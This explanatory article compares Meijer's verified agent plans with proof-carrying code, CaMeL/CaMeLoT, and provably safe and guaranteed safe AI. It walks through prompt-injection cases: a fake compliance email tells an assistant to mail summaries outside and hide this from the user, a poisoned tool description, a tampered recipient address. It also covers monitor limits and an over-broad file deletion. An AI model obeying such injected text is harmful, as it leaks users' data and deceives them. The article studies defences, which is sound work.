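# Erik Meijer's proposal to verify AI agents' plans, compared with proof-carrying code, provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI

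## What does Erik Meijer propose, and how does it work?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, for example to send an email or delete a file. The model only produces text. When it writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, the program around the model (the host) carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. This arrangement is seriously vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data, tool descriptions or tool results that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this vulnerability to the models' failure to enforce a security boundary inside a prompt. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were building tools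 to exploit it.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a specification, or safety policy, which states precisely what the program may do. Erik Meijer, a programming-language designer, wants to apply it to AI agents. The agent writes its plan as a program, and the host runs none of it until a checker has proved that it obeys the policy. Three earlier proposals also call for proof before action. George Necula and Peter Lee devised proof-carrying code in 1996 for software from untrusted sources. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's provably safe systems (2023) and the guaranteed safe AI of David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) are meant for much more powerful AI.

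Meijer became known for bringing ideas from functional programming into mainstream languages. According to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Erik Meijer*, he left Utrecht University for Microsoft around 2000 and helped create LINQ, which lets programmers write database-style queries inside languages such as C#. He later worked on the Hack language at Facebook, and in 2026 he was a research scholar at Leibniz Labs. His interest in proof predates his writing on attacks against agents. In a 2024 talk, *From AI Software Engineers to AI Knowledge Workers*, he presented Universalis, a small logic language in which a model writes programs for office workers. He kept the language simple so that those programs could be provably correct. A year later, in *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI*, he argued that training models to share human values neither scales nor composes. Because what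 counts as safe depends on the context, he would leave the base model unconstrained and use formal methods to enforce safety in a layer on top.

### The email attack and the usual defences

Meijer gives his fullest account of the proposal in *Guardians of the Agents*, a 2025 article in the magazine *ACM Queue*. Its main example is an email assistant with two tools, fetch_mail and send_email. A user, Michelle, asks it to fetch and summarize her emails. One message, posing as a compliance notice, claims that the company must back up all mailboxes externally. It instructs the assistant to send a summary to an outside address, skip the confirmation and leave this email out of its report. The assistant complies, and by the time Michelle reads a harmless-looking list of four messages, the attacker has the same list, including an invitation to discuss a start-up's funding round.

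Developers have several ways to guard against this, and Meijer finds fault with each. Evaluations, the tests that a model takes before release, can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out, just as software tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a pass, like a pass from a flaky test, gives little assurance. Guardrails, which filter a model's output while it runs, misfire on forbidden words and apply one culture's idea of what is inappropriate to another. A small change in the question can produce a large change in the answer. Michelle would learn of the theft from an audit of the logs only after it had happened. A pop-up before every tool call would give her a chance to stop it, but people who face such questions all day stop reading them and click "Allow".

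Runtime monitors are the most serious competitor to Meijer's proposal. He describes one kind, a security automaton, which is a small state machine that changes state with each tool call. An email to an outside domain moves it into an error state, and the host then stops the agent or alerts the user. Meijer objects that this is still reactive, because the agent has already fetched and processed private mail, and that a monitor cannot express some policies. The objection has little force in Michelle's case, since she asked the agent to read her mail and a monitor that blocks the outgoing message prevents the leak. It matters more for jobs with several linked actions, where a block can stop an agent partway through, after steps that nobody can reverse, as He, Desai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soteria*.

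### Write, check, run

Meijer's scheme first gives the model the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. From these the model writes a workflow, the program of tool calls, in a restricted format based on JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. Each step specifies a tool, its arguments, a name for the result and the next step. Michelle's workflow has three steps. The first calls fetch_mail and stores the result as emails_fetched. The second passes emails_fetched to a summarizing tool and stores the result as email_summary. The third returns email_summary to her.

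The names stand for values that do not exist yet. Meijer used such names in an earlier article, *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, which describes a system where a model can double a sum by writing 2×@Sum without ever seeing that the sum is 3. The newer design extends the idea from single values to the whole job. Once the workflow is complete, the host checks it against the policy, and an interpreter executes the steps only if the workflow passes.

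The attack on Michelle fails because the list of tool calls is fixed before fetch_mail retrieves the malicious email, so the text in the email cannot add a send_email step. Instructions hidden in any other tool result fail for the same reason. The email could still spoil the summary, because the summarizing tool is itself a call to a language model. Meijer would protect that tool with conventional guardrails and a prompt to label suspicious messages. As long as the summarizer has no tools of its own, the most the attack can do there is produce misleading text.

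Ordering does not protect against instructions that the model reads before it writes the workflow. A dishonest supplier can write in the mail-fetching tool's description that compliance requires sending summaries to an outside address after every fetch. A malicious user can add to the request that all workflows should contain such a step. In both cases the theft may appear in the finished workflow as an ordinary tool call, and only the check can stop it.

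For this example the policy consists of a source, a sink and a condition. The source is the result of the mail-fetching tool. The sink is the body of send_email, and the condition limits the ban to recipients outside valleysharks.com, the one domain that the policy exempts. The checker applies taint analysis, which traces whether data from a protected source can reach a forbidden destination in a program:

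1. It marks the fetched emails as tainted.
2. The summary derives from the emails, so the mark passes to the summary.
3. The workflow puts the summary into the body of a message to an outside address, which completes a path from source to sink, and the host rejects the workflow.

Meijer suggests using existing code-analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep for this job. The honest workflow passes because it contains no send_email step. A workflow that mailed the summary to an address inside valleysharks.com would also pass.

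Meijer models the separation of code and data on the cure for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field and the database executes them. David C warns against the comparison, because a language model has no internal boundary that a programmer could repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* also reports the official's advice that defenders should work on reducing the weakness's impact, because it may never disappear. Meijer's design largely avoids this problem by putting the boundary outside the model, where it holds for all data that arrives after planning. The request and the tool descriptions still mix inside the model during planning, so the design depends on the check at that stage.

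### Deleting two files out of three

Taint analysis looks only for forbidden flows of data. To show that a workflow does what the user asked and nothing else, a verifier needs fuller specifications, with a precondition that must hold before a step and a postcondition that must hold after it. Meijer mentions Z3 and Dafny, two tools that can reason about these conditions automatically, and uses a small example to show how a specification can go wrong.

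Suppose a folder holds foo.txt, bar.txt and baz.txt. (Meijer names only foo.txt and bar.txt; baz.txt is added here to show the damage.) The user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The tool delete_file accepts a pattern as well as a name, and the model writes one call, delete_file("*.txt"), instead of two. This also deletes baz.txt, which the user did not ask to delete.

Let *before* and *after* be the sets of files on the disk before and after a step or workflow. The obvious postcondition for the tool is that every file matching the pattern has gone:

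f ∈ glob(pattern) ⇒ f ∉ after

The obvious postcondition for the workflow is that the two files have gone:

foo.txt ∉ after and bar.txt ∉ after

Both names match "*.txt", so the tool's postcondition implies the workflow's, and the verifier accepts a plan that destroys baz.txt. Meijer does not blame the model, which met the specification it had. He connects the trouble to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969: a statement of what an action changes leaves open what it leaves alone. The remedy is a frame condition, the part of a specification that says what must stay unchanged. Meijer adds one to the tool, so that files outside the pattern keep their status:

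f ∉ glob(pattern) ⇒ (f ∈ after ⇔ f ∈ before)

With this clause in place, Meijer writes, the "*.txt" version fails to verify. Under the two printed specifications, however, that destructive plan still passes, because the verifier can still prove that foo.txt and bar.txt are gone. At each call, a verifier discards its earlier facts about whatever the call might alter and then assumes the tool's postcondition, as LARA's *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, a teaching page from a Swiss research group, illustrates. The new clause therefore only adds an assumption, which cannot break a proof that already succeeded. It also doesn't apply to baz.txt, which matches the pattern.

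To reject that plan, the workflow needs a frame condition of its own:

f ∉ {foo.txt, bar.txt} ⇒ (f ∈ after ⇔ f ∈ before)

A disk that holds baz.txt before the workflow runs but not afterwards is now a counterexample. The verifier can find it without looking at the user's real disk, because the proof has to cover every disk the workflow might run on.

The clause on the tool is still necessary for the verifier to accept the careful plan, which deletes foo.txt and then bar.txt by name. Without the clause, the specifications would allow the call that deletes bar.txt to bring foo.txt back, so the verifier would reject the careful plan along with the destructive one.

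| Where the frame condition stands | Delete foo.txt, then bar.txt | Delete "*.txt" |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | rejected | accepted |
| On the tool only | accepted | accepted |
| On the workflow only | rejected | rejected |
| On both | accepted | rejected |

Fixing the omission takes one line, but an expert on programming languages made this mistake in a specification of a few lines, for a task as simple as deleting two files.

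Java and .NET verify code before it runs but check array bounds at run time. Meijer expects agents to need the same mixture of static and run-time checks. For example, if an email workflow looked up its recipient in an address book, nobody could tell before it ran whether the address would be internal. The host would have to either reject the workflow or test the address just before sending.

He also concedes that nobody had formally measured how writing a plan first affects an agent's usefulness, though he saw strong indications that models reason better in code. He and colleagues have since reported that a similar system, which keeps a runtime monitor, completes tasks more successfully than rival methods. Some jobs may not fit the format at all. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that static analysis cannot verify plans that agents generate at run time in response to what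 they find, and describes such planning as the dominant way agents work in practice.

### The two talks of 2026

Meijer (2026) began *Return of the Theorem*, the first of two talks that year, with the burden of proof. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person harms society more than freeing a guilty one. With agents, by contrast, he thinks an unsafe action can do great harm, while wrongly rejecting a plan does almost none, since the model can write another. He therefore presumes that an agent's plan is unsafe until it is proven safe.

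Meijer's example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. In Meijer's version, the customer says he wants a Chevy and has a budget of $1, and the model responds with a program in Universalis. The program looks like English but consists of Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "this holds if all of these hold". The dealer's business rules, written in the same language, list the prices and forbid selling below a floor price.

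Meijer's way of comparing the two is to read each as a table, that is, as a set of tuples. Let R be the set of all combinations (customer, model, price) that the rules permit, and P the set of combinations to which the plan would commit the dealer. The plan is safe if P is a subset of R:

for all c, m, p: P(c, m, p) ⇒ R(c, m, p)

An SMT solver, a program such as Z3 that automatically searches for a counterexample to a logical formula, tests this by looking for a deal in P that is missing from R. Meijer compares it to testing whether all swans are white by searching for a black one. Suppose the Chevy has a floor price of $20,000 (an invented figure). If the plan accepts whatever the customer offers, P contains (customer, Chevy, 1). R does not contain this tuple, because 1 is less than 20,000, so the solver returns it as the reason for rejecting the plan. If the plan instead agrees only to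 prices that are both within the budget and at or above the floor, no price qualifies. P is then empty, so the plan passes even though the customer gets no car.

A plan that does nothing always passes this test, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Meijer therefore also wants the verifier to establish that the program does what the user asked. This requires a specification of the request, which his architecture gets by "auto-formalizing" the user's question.

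The same method applies to other dangers. To detect a keylogger hidden in a downloaded skill, the solver searches for a path from the keyboard to the web. For permissions, it searches for a user who can perform an action without the right to do so. Meijer prefers Horn clauses to Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, because solvers can handle Horn clauses automatically and anyone who understands SQL can read them. He rules out Python because importing a module can change what addition does.

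At the AI Engineer World's Fair on 30 June 2026, Meijer (2026) restated the argument in *In Code They Act, In Proof We Trust* using types, the notation programmers use to record what a function takes and returns. A chatbot has the type Question → Answer. One could try to add a contract stating that, given a proper question, the model returns a safe answer. In the transcript that accompanies AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), Meijer calls a formal proof of this impossible, because the safety of an answer in free text is "not a mathematical property". He says this is why so many companies use one model to judge another. The limit does not worry him much, because he thinks words do no harm until a human acts on them. But it means that his method can cover the emails an agent sends on Michelle's behalf without certifying that her summary is true or harmless.

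Tools change the type to Question → IO Answer, where IO marks a computation that can affect the world on its way to the answer. Such an agent might empty a bank account and delete the user's files, then return a safe sentence. Meijer first has the model hand over the computation without running it, so that a separate component can run it later. But a program can run a value of type IO but cannot inspect it, so he has the model return a program that represents the computation, together with a proof that the program is safe. He represents the program as a free monad, a data structure that records each operation and whatever follows it. A checker can trace the data flows in this structure before an interpreter executes anything.

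The attached proof also shifts the hard work to the model, which has to find the proof, while the host only has to check it. CodeQL or an SMT solver, by contrast, reaches its verdict without the agent's help. Meijer had already recommended this division of labour in *Return of the Theorem*, comparing it to Sudoku, where filling in the grid is hard but checking a finished one is easy. At the World's Fair, he told the audience he was "just stealing" the idea from proof-carrying code, which dates from the 1990s.

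## How much of this is proof-carrying code, and has it been built?

Proof-carrying code began as a way for an operating system to safely run an application's code inside its kernel, the core of the system. Running some of its code there often makes an application faster, but a stray memory access can corrupt everything else on the machine. The kernel could interpret the code one instruction at a time or add safety checks to it, but both methods slow it down. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the application send its code with a proof that the code is safe. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

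### How a program carries its proof

Their worked example uses a kernel table in which each process has a two-word entry, made up of a tag and a data word. A process may read both words but may change the data word only when the tag is not zero. In the example, a process tries to install a routine that adds 1 to its data word. If the tag is at address *a*, the data word is at *a* + 8.

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for translating machine code into logic, the axioms that a proof may use, and a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees when it starts the routine. Here the precondition is: readable(a) and readable(a + 8) and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(a + 8)).
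2. The producer of the code applies the translation rules, working backwards from the last instruction. A read adds the demand that its address be readable, a write adds the demand that its address be writable, and a branch splits the demands into two cases. The result is the safety predicate. Leaving out some 64-bit arithmetic, it states for this routine that, for every *a* and every state of memory: precondition ⇒ readable(a + 8) and readable(a) and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(a + 8)).
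3. The producer proves the predicate and ships the proof with the machine code.
4. The kernel computes the predicate again from the code it has received. It then runs a proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects a proof without having to find it. If the proof is valid and proves that predicate, the kernel runs the code with no further checks.

The proof is easy here because the precondition covers everything the predicate requires. If the routine wrote to the data word without first testing the tag, its predicate would require writable(a + 8) in all cases. The precondition guarantees that only when the tag is not zero, so no proof could exist.

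The fourth step also explains why tampering can't make the kernel accept code that violates the policy. If someone deletes the test of the tag before the code reaches the kernel, the kernel computes a stricter predicate and finds that the enclosed proof doesn't establish it. A damaged proof is either invalid or proves the wrong statement. Altered code can pass only if its predicate is unchanged or it comes with a valid proof of the new one, and in both cases the code still obeys the policy. The kernel therefore doesn't need cryptography or trust in the producer. But an attacker could still replace the routine with one that does nothing and supply a valid proof for it, because the proof shows only that the code is safe, not that it is useful.

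In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) says the receiver still has to trust that its own policy is sound and that the checker is implemented correctly. The checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof for the table routine.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, routines that scan each incoming network packet and determine whether to pass it to an application. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also required all branches to go forward, which guarantees that the filter finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and proved that each obeyed the policy, but not that it picked the right packets.

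| Filter | Accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

On 200,000 packets from a busy university network, the proof-carrying filters ran faster than every alternative. Filters for the BSD Packet Filter, which interprets them, were about ten times slower. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25% faster than filters protected by Software Fault Isolation, which inserts checks on memory operations, and faster than filters in the safe language Modula-3. Filter 4's proof had to be checked only once, and the filter's speed made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and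 28,000 compared with Software Fault Isolation. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, that took between about one second and half a minute.

Finding the proofs was harder than checking them. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, needed 5 to 10 seconds for a filter, thousands of times as long as the check. Sometimes it could not continue until the programmer added another fact about arithmetic. The filters had no loops. For a checksum routine with a loop, the researchers had to write by hand the loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. They regarded such invariants as the main obstacle to automatic proof for general assembly code.

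Meijer compares his proposal to the bytecode verification that Java and .NET perform before they run a program, a related technique that is much more widely used. Bytecode verification ensures memory safety, correct types and proper access control, and it needs no separate proof because the code contains the type information that the verifier uses. Its wide use shows that checking before execution can work on an enormous scale, though for a narrow set of properties. Necula and Lee pointed out that Java's types could not express even the rule about the tag and the data word.

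### What changes when an agent writes the program

Meijer keeps the outline of the 1996 proof-carrying code scheme, with the agent as the untrusted producer and the host as the receiver. He credits the idea but doesn't compare his proposal with it in detail, so the differences below are inferences from the papers.

Meijer's policies concern money, data flow and permissions, while the early work on proof-carrying code concerned memory. The logic can handle this, and Necula and Lee already expected policies on locks and resource use. The basic terms are harder to define. "Readable" and "writable" have exact meanings on a processor, and one description of the processor serves every program that runs on it. An agent's basic actions, however, are calls to outside tools, and somebody has to describe each tool by hand. If the policy treated every address at Michelle's company as internal, but one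 was a mailing list with outside members, the proof would succeed and her mail would still leak. In *Background And Related Work*, the developers of clauz3, a tool that checks Python programs written by agents, warn that a proof is only as reliable as these trusted descriptions.

The benefits of checking in advance also differ. A kernel checks a packet filter once and runs it on millions of packets, so removing the run-time checks saves a lot of time. A plan to summarize one morning's mail may run only once, so removing them would save little. The main benefit for agents is that the host accepts or refuses the whole plan before its first irreversible step.

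### Who finds the proof?

At the start of his article, Meijer requires the agent to generate a formal proof that its planned actions are safe. In his examples, the workflow arrives without a proof, and the host looks for violations itself using CodeQL, Semgrep, Z3 or Dafny. Only the first arrangement is proof-carrying code in the strict sense. His two 2026 talks are split in the same way.

A host that does the search itself also has to supply the computing time. Taint analysis on a three-step workflow needs very little. For a complicated policy, a solver may run out of time before it finds an answer, and the host then has to refuse a plan that may be safe.

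The two arrangements also differ in their trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. With a supplied proof, the host trusts its policy, the tool descriptions, the interpreter and a small checker. If the host runs the analysis, it must also trust the analyser, which is usually a far larger program. A bug that makes a solver overlook a counterexample would let an unsafe plan through. The host can reduce this risk by using a solver that outputs a proof and verifying that proof with a small, separate checker.

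Supplied proofs can also cover more policies. A host that depends on automatic tools has to keep its rules simple enough for them, which is one reason Meijer likes Horn clauses. A proof checker can accept an argument that no automatic tool would have found, such as an induction over a loop, provided the model can find it. The need to find such proofs was a serious restriction in 1996, but Meijer told his World's Fair audience that models can now generate the proofs his scheme needs. One advantage of automatic tools is that a solver that rejects a plan can produce a case that breaks the rules, which the model can use to repair the plan. A faulty proof doesn't show whether the plan itself is unsafe.

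In either arrangement, the host has to control what gets proved. Necula and Lee's kernel computes the predicate itself, so a producer can't substitute an easier one. clauz3 gives up some of this control by letting the agent propose the contract its program will satisfy. The user reads the contract and can accept it, reject it or ask for a stronger one.

### Systems that check plans before they run

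*Proof-Carrying Plans* (Schwaab and colleagues, 2019) linked planning to proof for classical planning software, before language-model agents existed. Several groups have since built checkers for language-model agents, but no agent in the systems described below delivers a finished safety proof with each plan.

At the end of his World's Fair talk, Meijer pointed to an implementation on GitHub by Nada Amin of Harvard and other academics. This is probably Guardians, an open-source version of the scheme in his article. An operator writes the policy and declares the tools. According to clauz3's developers, Guardians applies taint rules and uses Z3 to check conditions before and after each step. They say it also runs security automata over the planned sequence of calls, whereas Meijer had introduced these automata as run-time monitors.

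clauz3 likewise has the host do the proving, with Z3, although its developers call a supplied proof a natural next step. It has a neat way around the frame problem that complicated Meijer's file-deletion example. clauz3 derives a complete list of the effects a program can have and treats anything missing from the list as impossible. A contract such as "write only under this folder" therefore covers the rest of the disk without a separate frame condition. On the other hand, clauz3 cannot yet trace where a value came from, so it can restrict who receives an email but cannot forbid the contents of Michelle's inbox from appearing in it.

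CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-measured of the related systems. One model writes the plan as a restricted Python program and never receives untrusted data. A second model, which has no tools, extracts what the plan needs from that data. An interpreter runs the plan, labels every value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks those labels against a policy at each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

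CaMeL makes its policy decisions during the run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the run and cites Meijer's case for combining the two kinds of check. One of its examples shows why a fixed list of tool calls is not enough. A plan reads a chat channel, uses the second model to extract Bob's email address from the messages, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step but can change the address.

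CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine, with states for the points in the program, and marks the extracted address as tainted. The policy, in a logic for statements about sequences of events, reads:

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state of every possible run". A program called a model checker finds a run in which the recipient is tainted and returns it as a counterexample. The planning model then uses the counterexample to rewrite the plan. CaMeLoT considers every possible number of passes through a loop, so it doesn't miss a violation in a later pass but may block some safe plans.

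Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo tools before execution. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. They then ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model. CaMeL completed 49 and CaMeLoT 51. In 22 cases both systems let through a plan that did not do what the user wanted, and in another 17 both blocked the plan. The test contained no attacks, so those 17 blocks were all of ordinary requests.

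That result bears on Meijer's view that wrongly rejecting a plan does almost no harm because the model can write another. The researchers had switched off repair of rejected plans for this test, so the 17 cases are all failures of a first plan, and some might have passed on a second attempt. Other tasks, which require the agent to act on data from outside, may have no plan that the policy allows.

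CaMeLoT can also check rules that require something to happen. In a second experiment, an agent on a security team investigated an alert and could disconnect a computer from the network. It had to follow seven rules, including one that required approval before disconnection and another that required every ticket to be eventually resolved or escalated. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had built to break these rules, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows the difference in what the two systems can express but is little evidence of how often such violations occur. Rules that require something to happen fill a gap in Meijer's subset test, which a plan that does nothing always passes. Such a plan would fail a rule that the agent must eventually disconnect the computer.

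Such rules can also come from the user's request. CaMeLoT has a model choose from a fixed list of requirement types. Ordinary code then translates the model's choices into formulas and rejects any that mention unknown tools. One type forbids all side effects that the user did not ask for. This resembles a frame condition, but it applies to whole tools, so it would stop an unrequested email but would not, on its own, stop delete_file("*.txt") when the user had asked for two deletions.

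### Proofs about the framework and about the steps

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove properties of the framework, the host software that turns a model's output into actions. In their proof the AI is a procedure that may return any action of the permitted types, so the result holds however capable or hostile the model is. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved in Dafny that the framework reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps.

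Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. As in 1996, finding proofs took much more work than checking them, but here one proof covers every plan the framework runs. The tradeoff is a weaker policy, whose three rules do not restrict where data goes. An agent with approved tools for reading and sending mail could therefore forward Michelle's inbox without breaking any of them. The framework also refuses a forbidden action only when the agent attempts it, which can leave a job half done.

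The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney note that one general-purpose action, such as running any shell command, would make the guarantee worthless. They also found that a faulty specification can go undetected. When their template had no field for what a program did, a model that could see the program's code left the corresponding field empty. The resulting safety statement was true only because it applied to nothing, but it passed Dafny and three tests meant to catch bad specifications.

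*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check whether the steps of a workflow fit together. Each step is an English instruction to a language model, and another model annotates it with a precondition and a postcondition. Lean then verifies that every precondition follows from what earlier steps have established. This would catch, for instance, a step that reads a field no earlier step has produced.

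Wang and colleagues tested five models on 50 hard software-engineering problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed the check outperformed those that failed it by an average of 11.94%. This result compares different workflows, so it shows that the check picks out better ones, but it doesn't measure safety. The proof depends on an assumption, called LLMExec, that if a step's precondition holds, the model can carry out the step so that its postcondition holds. The system tests this assumption on actual runs, partly by asking another model to judge. A prompt injection can break the assumption, because a model that reads a malicious email during a summarizing step may not carry out the step as instructed.

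## What do provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI promise beyond this?

The checkers described so far mostly examine one agent's plan and assume that the computer running the check is secure. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, wanted to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), even if it is hostile or works for someone who is. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that controlling it requires proofs about the AI's software, the chips that run it and the machines through which it could do harm.

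### Why proof might be the only path

Their argument is that no intelligence can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible, so people don't have to understand or trust the AI that finds a safety proof. They only have to understand the specification and the proof checker, and the checker can be very small. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python.

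Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that nothing short of proof is enough. By this theorem, any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful AGI may find it, and a malicious one will use it. They accept that a system could in theory be safe without anyone checking a proof, but people would then have to judge its safety from evidence, which an adversary can fake.

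The step from "no proof" to "some way to violate it" works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. If the description is incomplete, a safe system may have no proof because the axioms leave out a fact that makes it safe. Even if a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find, since the theorem sets no limit on a proof's length. The argument supports the claim that people without a proof can't be certain a system is safe, but it doesn't show that every system without a known proof has a flaw.

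### Proofs from the chip upwards

The scheme starts with provably compliant hardware, such as a lock that opens only for the right key or a graphics processor (GPU) that runs only proven programs. This hardware runs proof-carrying code, which Tegmark and Omohundro extend from memory safety to anything that people can specify precisely. Provable contracts, which are rules built into secure hardware, govern physical actions. The hardware checks that an action complies before a drone takes off or a laboratory machine starts. Further contracts control who may change the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

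Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would produce nothing without a proof that it was safe for humans. The data centre's GPUs would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need their own proof of safety. Blocking any one of these stages would stop the attack.

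An operator can adopt Meijer's check independently, but Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme works only if every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware takes part, so they want governments to require it. They compare this to drug approval in the United States, except that chips would enforce the standard automatically.

They would use neural networks to learn a task and ordinary code to perform it, because they consider a large network's inner workings too messy to verify directly. Networks learn well because their output varies smoothly with their internal settings, so training can improve those settings in small steps. That advantage no longer matters once training is over.

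Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to turn what a network has learned into code. A language model could write the program itself, and eventually the proof too, but it might already have to be an AGI to put all of its own knowledge into code. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the algorithm from the first using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. As a test, they suggest training a network on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, then recovering the sorting method as verified code. Sorting is a convenient case because it has a short, exact specification, which nobody has for a good translation or a helpful answer.

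Some targets don't depend on any of this. One is a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. That is easy to specify, yet basic software still turns out to have flaws that let people in without them. Another is an AI chip that runs only while it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so whoever issues the tokens can shut it down. A third is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It would need a list of forbidden sequences, a proof that the control software rejects them all, and a proof that nobody can bypass the software by tampering with the machine. Meijer's scheme doesn't address that kind of tampering.

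### A model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, fit this proposal and several others into one framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. An AI system is guaranteed safe, in their sense, if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
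- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof covering every input, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit, which more computation makes more accurate. The AI can remain a black box, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would usually replace it with readable code.

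In the formal version, a policy π chooses the AI's next action from its past observations and actions. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification φ assigns the policy and world model together a number φ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if this number falls within a permitted range. For a DNA synthesis system, the number might be the probability of making a harmful sequence, and the range might be anything below one in a million (an invented figure).

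The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known odds. Human behaviour is the main example. The model can list the ways a person might act without assigning each one a probability, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case.

A specification about outputs doesn't need a world model. A program can enforce "make no sequence on this list" just by comparing sequences. "Make nothing that causes disease" is a specification about outcomes, and checking it requires a model of how molecules affect the body. Similarly, a checker can determine from the plan of Michelle's email assistant whether a message is going to an outside address, but not whether a rival will hear about the start-up's funding round, because that depends on what the recipients do with the message.

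Dalrymple and colleagues also see a political use for such guarantees. Regulators and the public could examine the specification and dispute its assumptions. Rival governments or companies could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections have made nuclear treaties workable.

### The three ladders

Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, on a separate scale for each component:

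| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
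| 4 | Models verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognize human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by humans | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
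| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

World models at levels 0 and 5 look alike, but at level 0 the developers have assumptions that nobody has stated, while at level 5 the proof needs no assumptions about the world. Developers can mix levels within one system, for instance by using a strong model of a robot's sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

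Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. At lower levels, a search may find many failures without showing how many remain. They add that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a small program can check a proof that no human could read.

### What an imperfect model costs

A proof relative to a world model is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the cost of errors with a simple calculation. Suppose the verifier has proved that a policy is safe for *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it is right at any one step is then at least 1 − ε. The chance that it is right at every step, so that the proof applies throughout, is at least:

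(1 − ε)ⁿ

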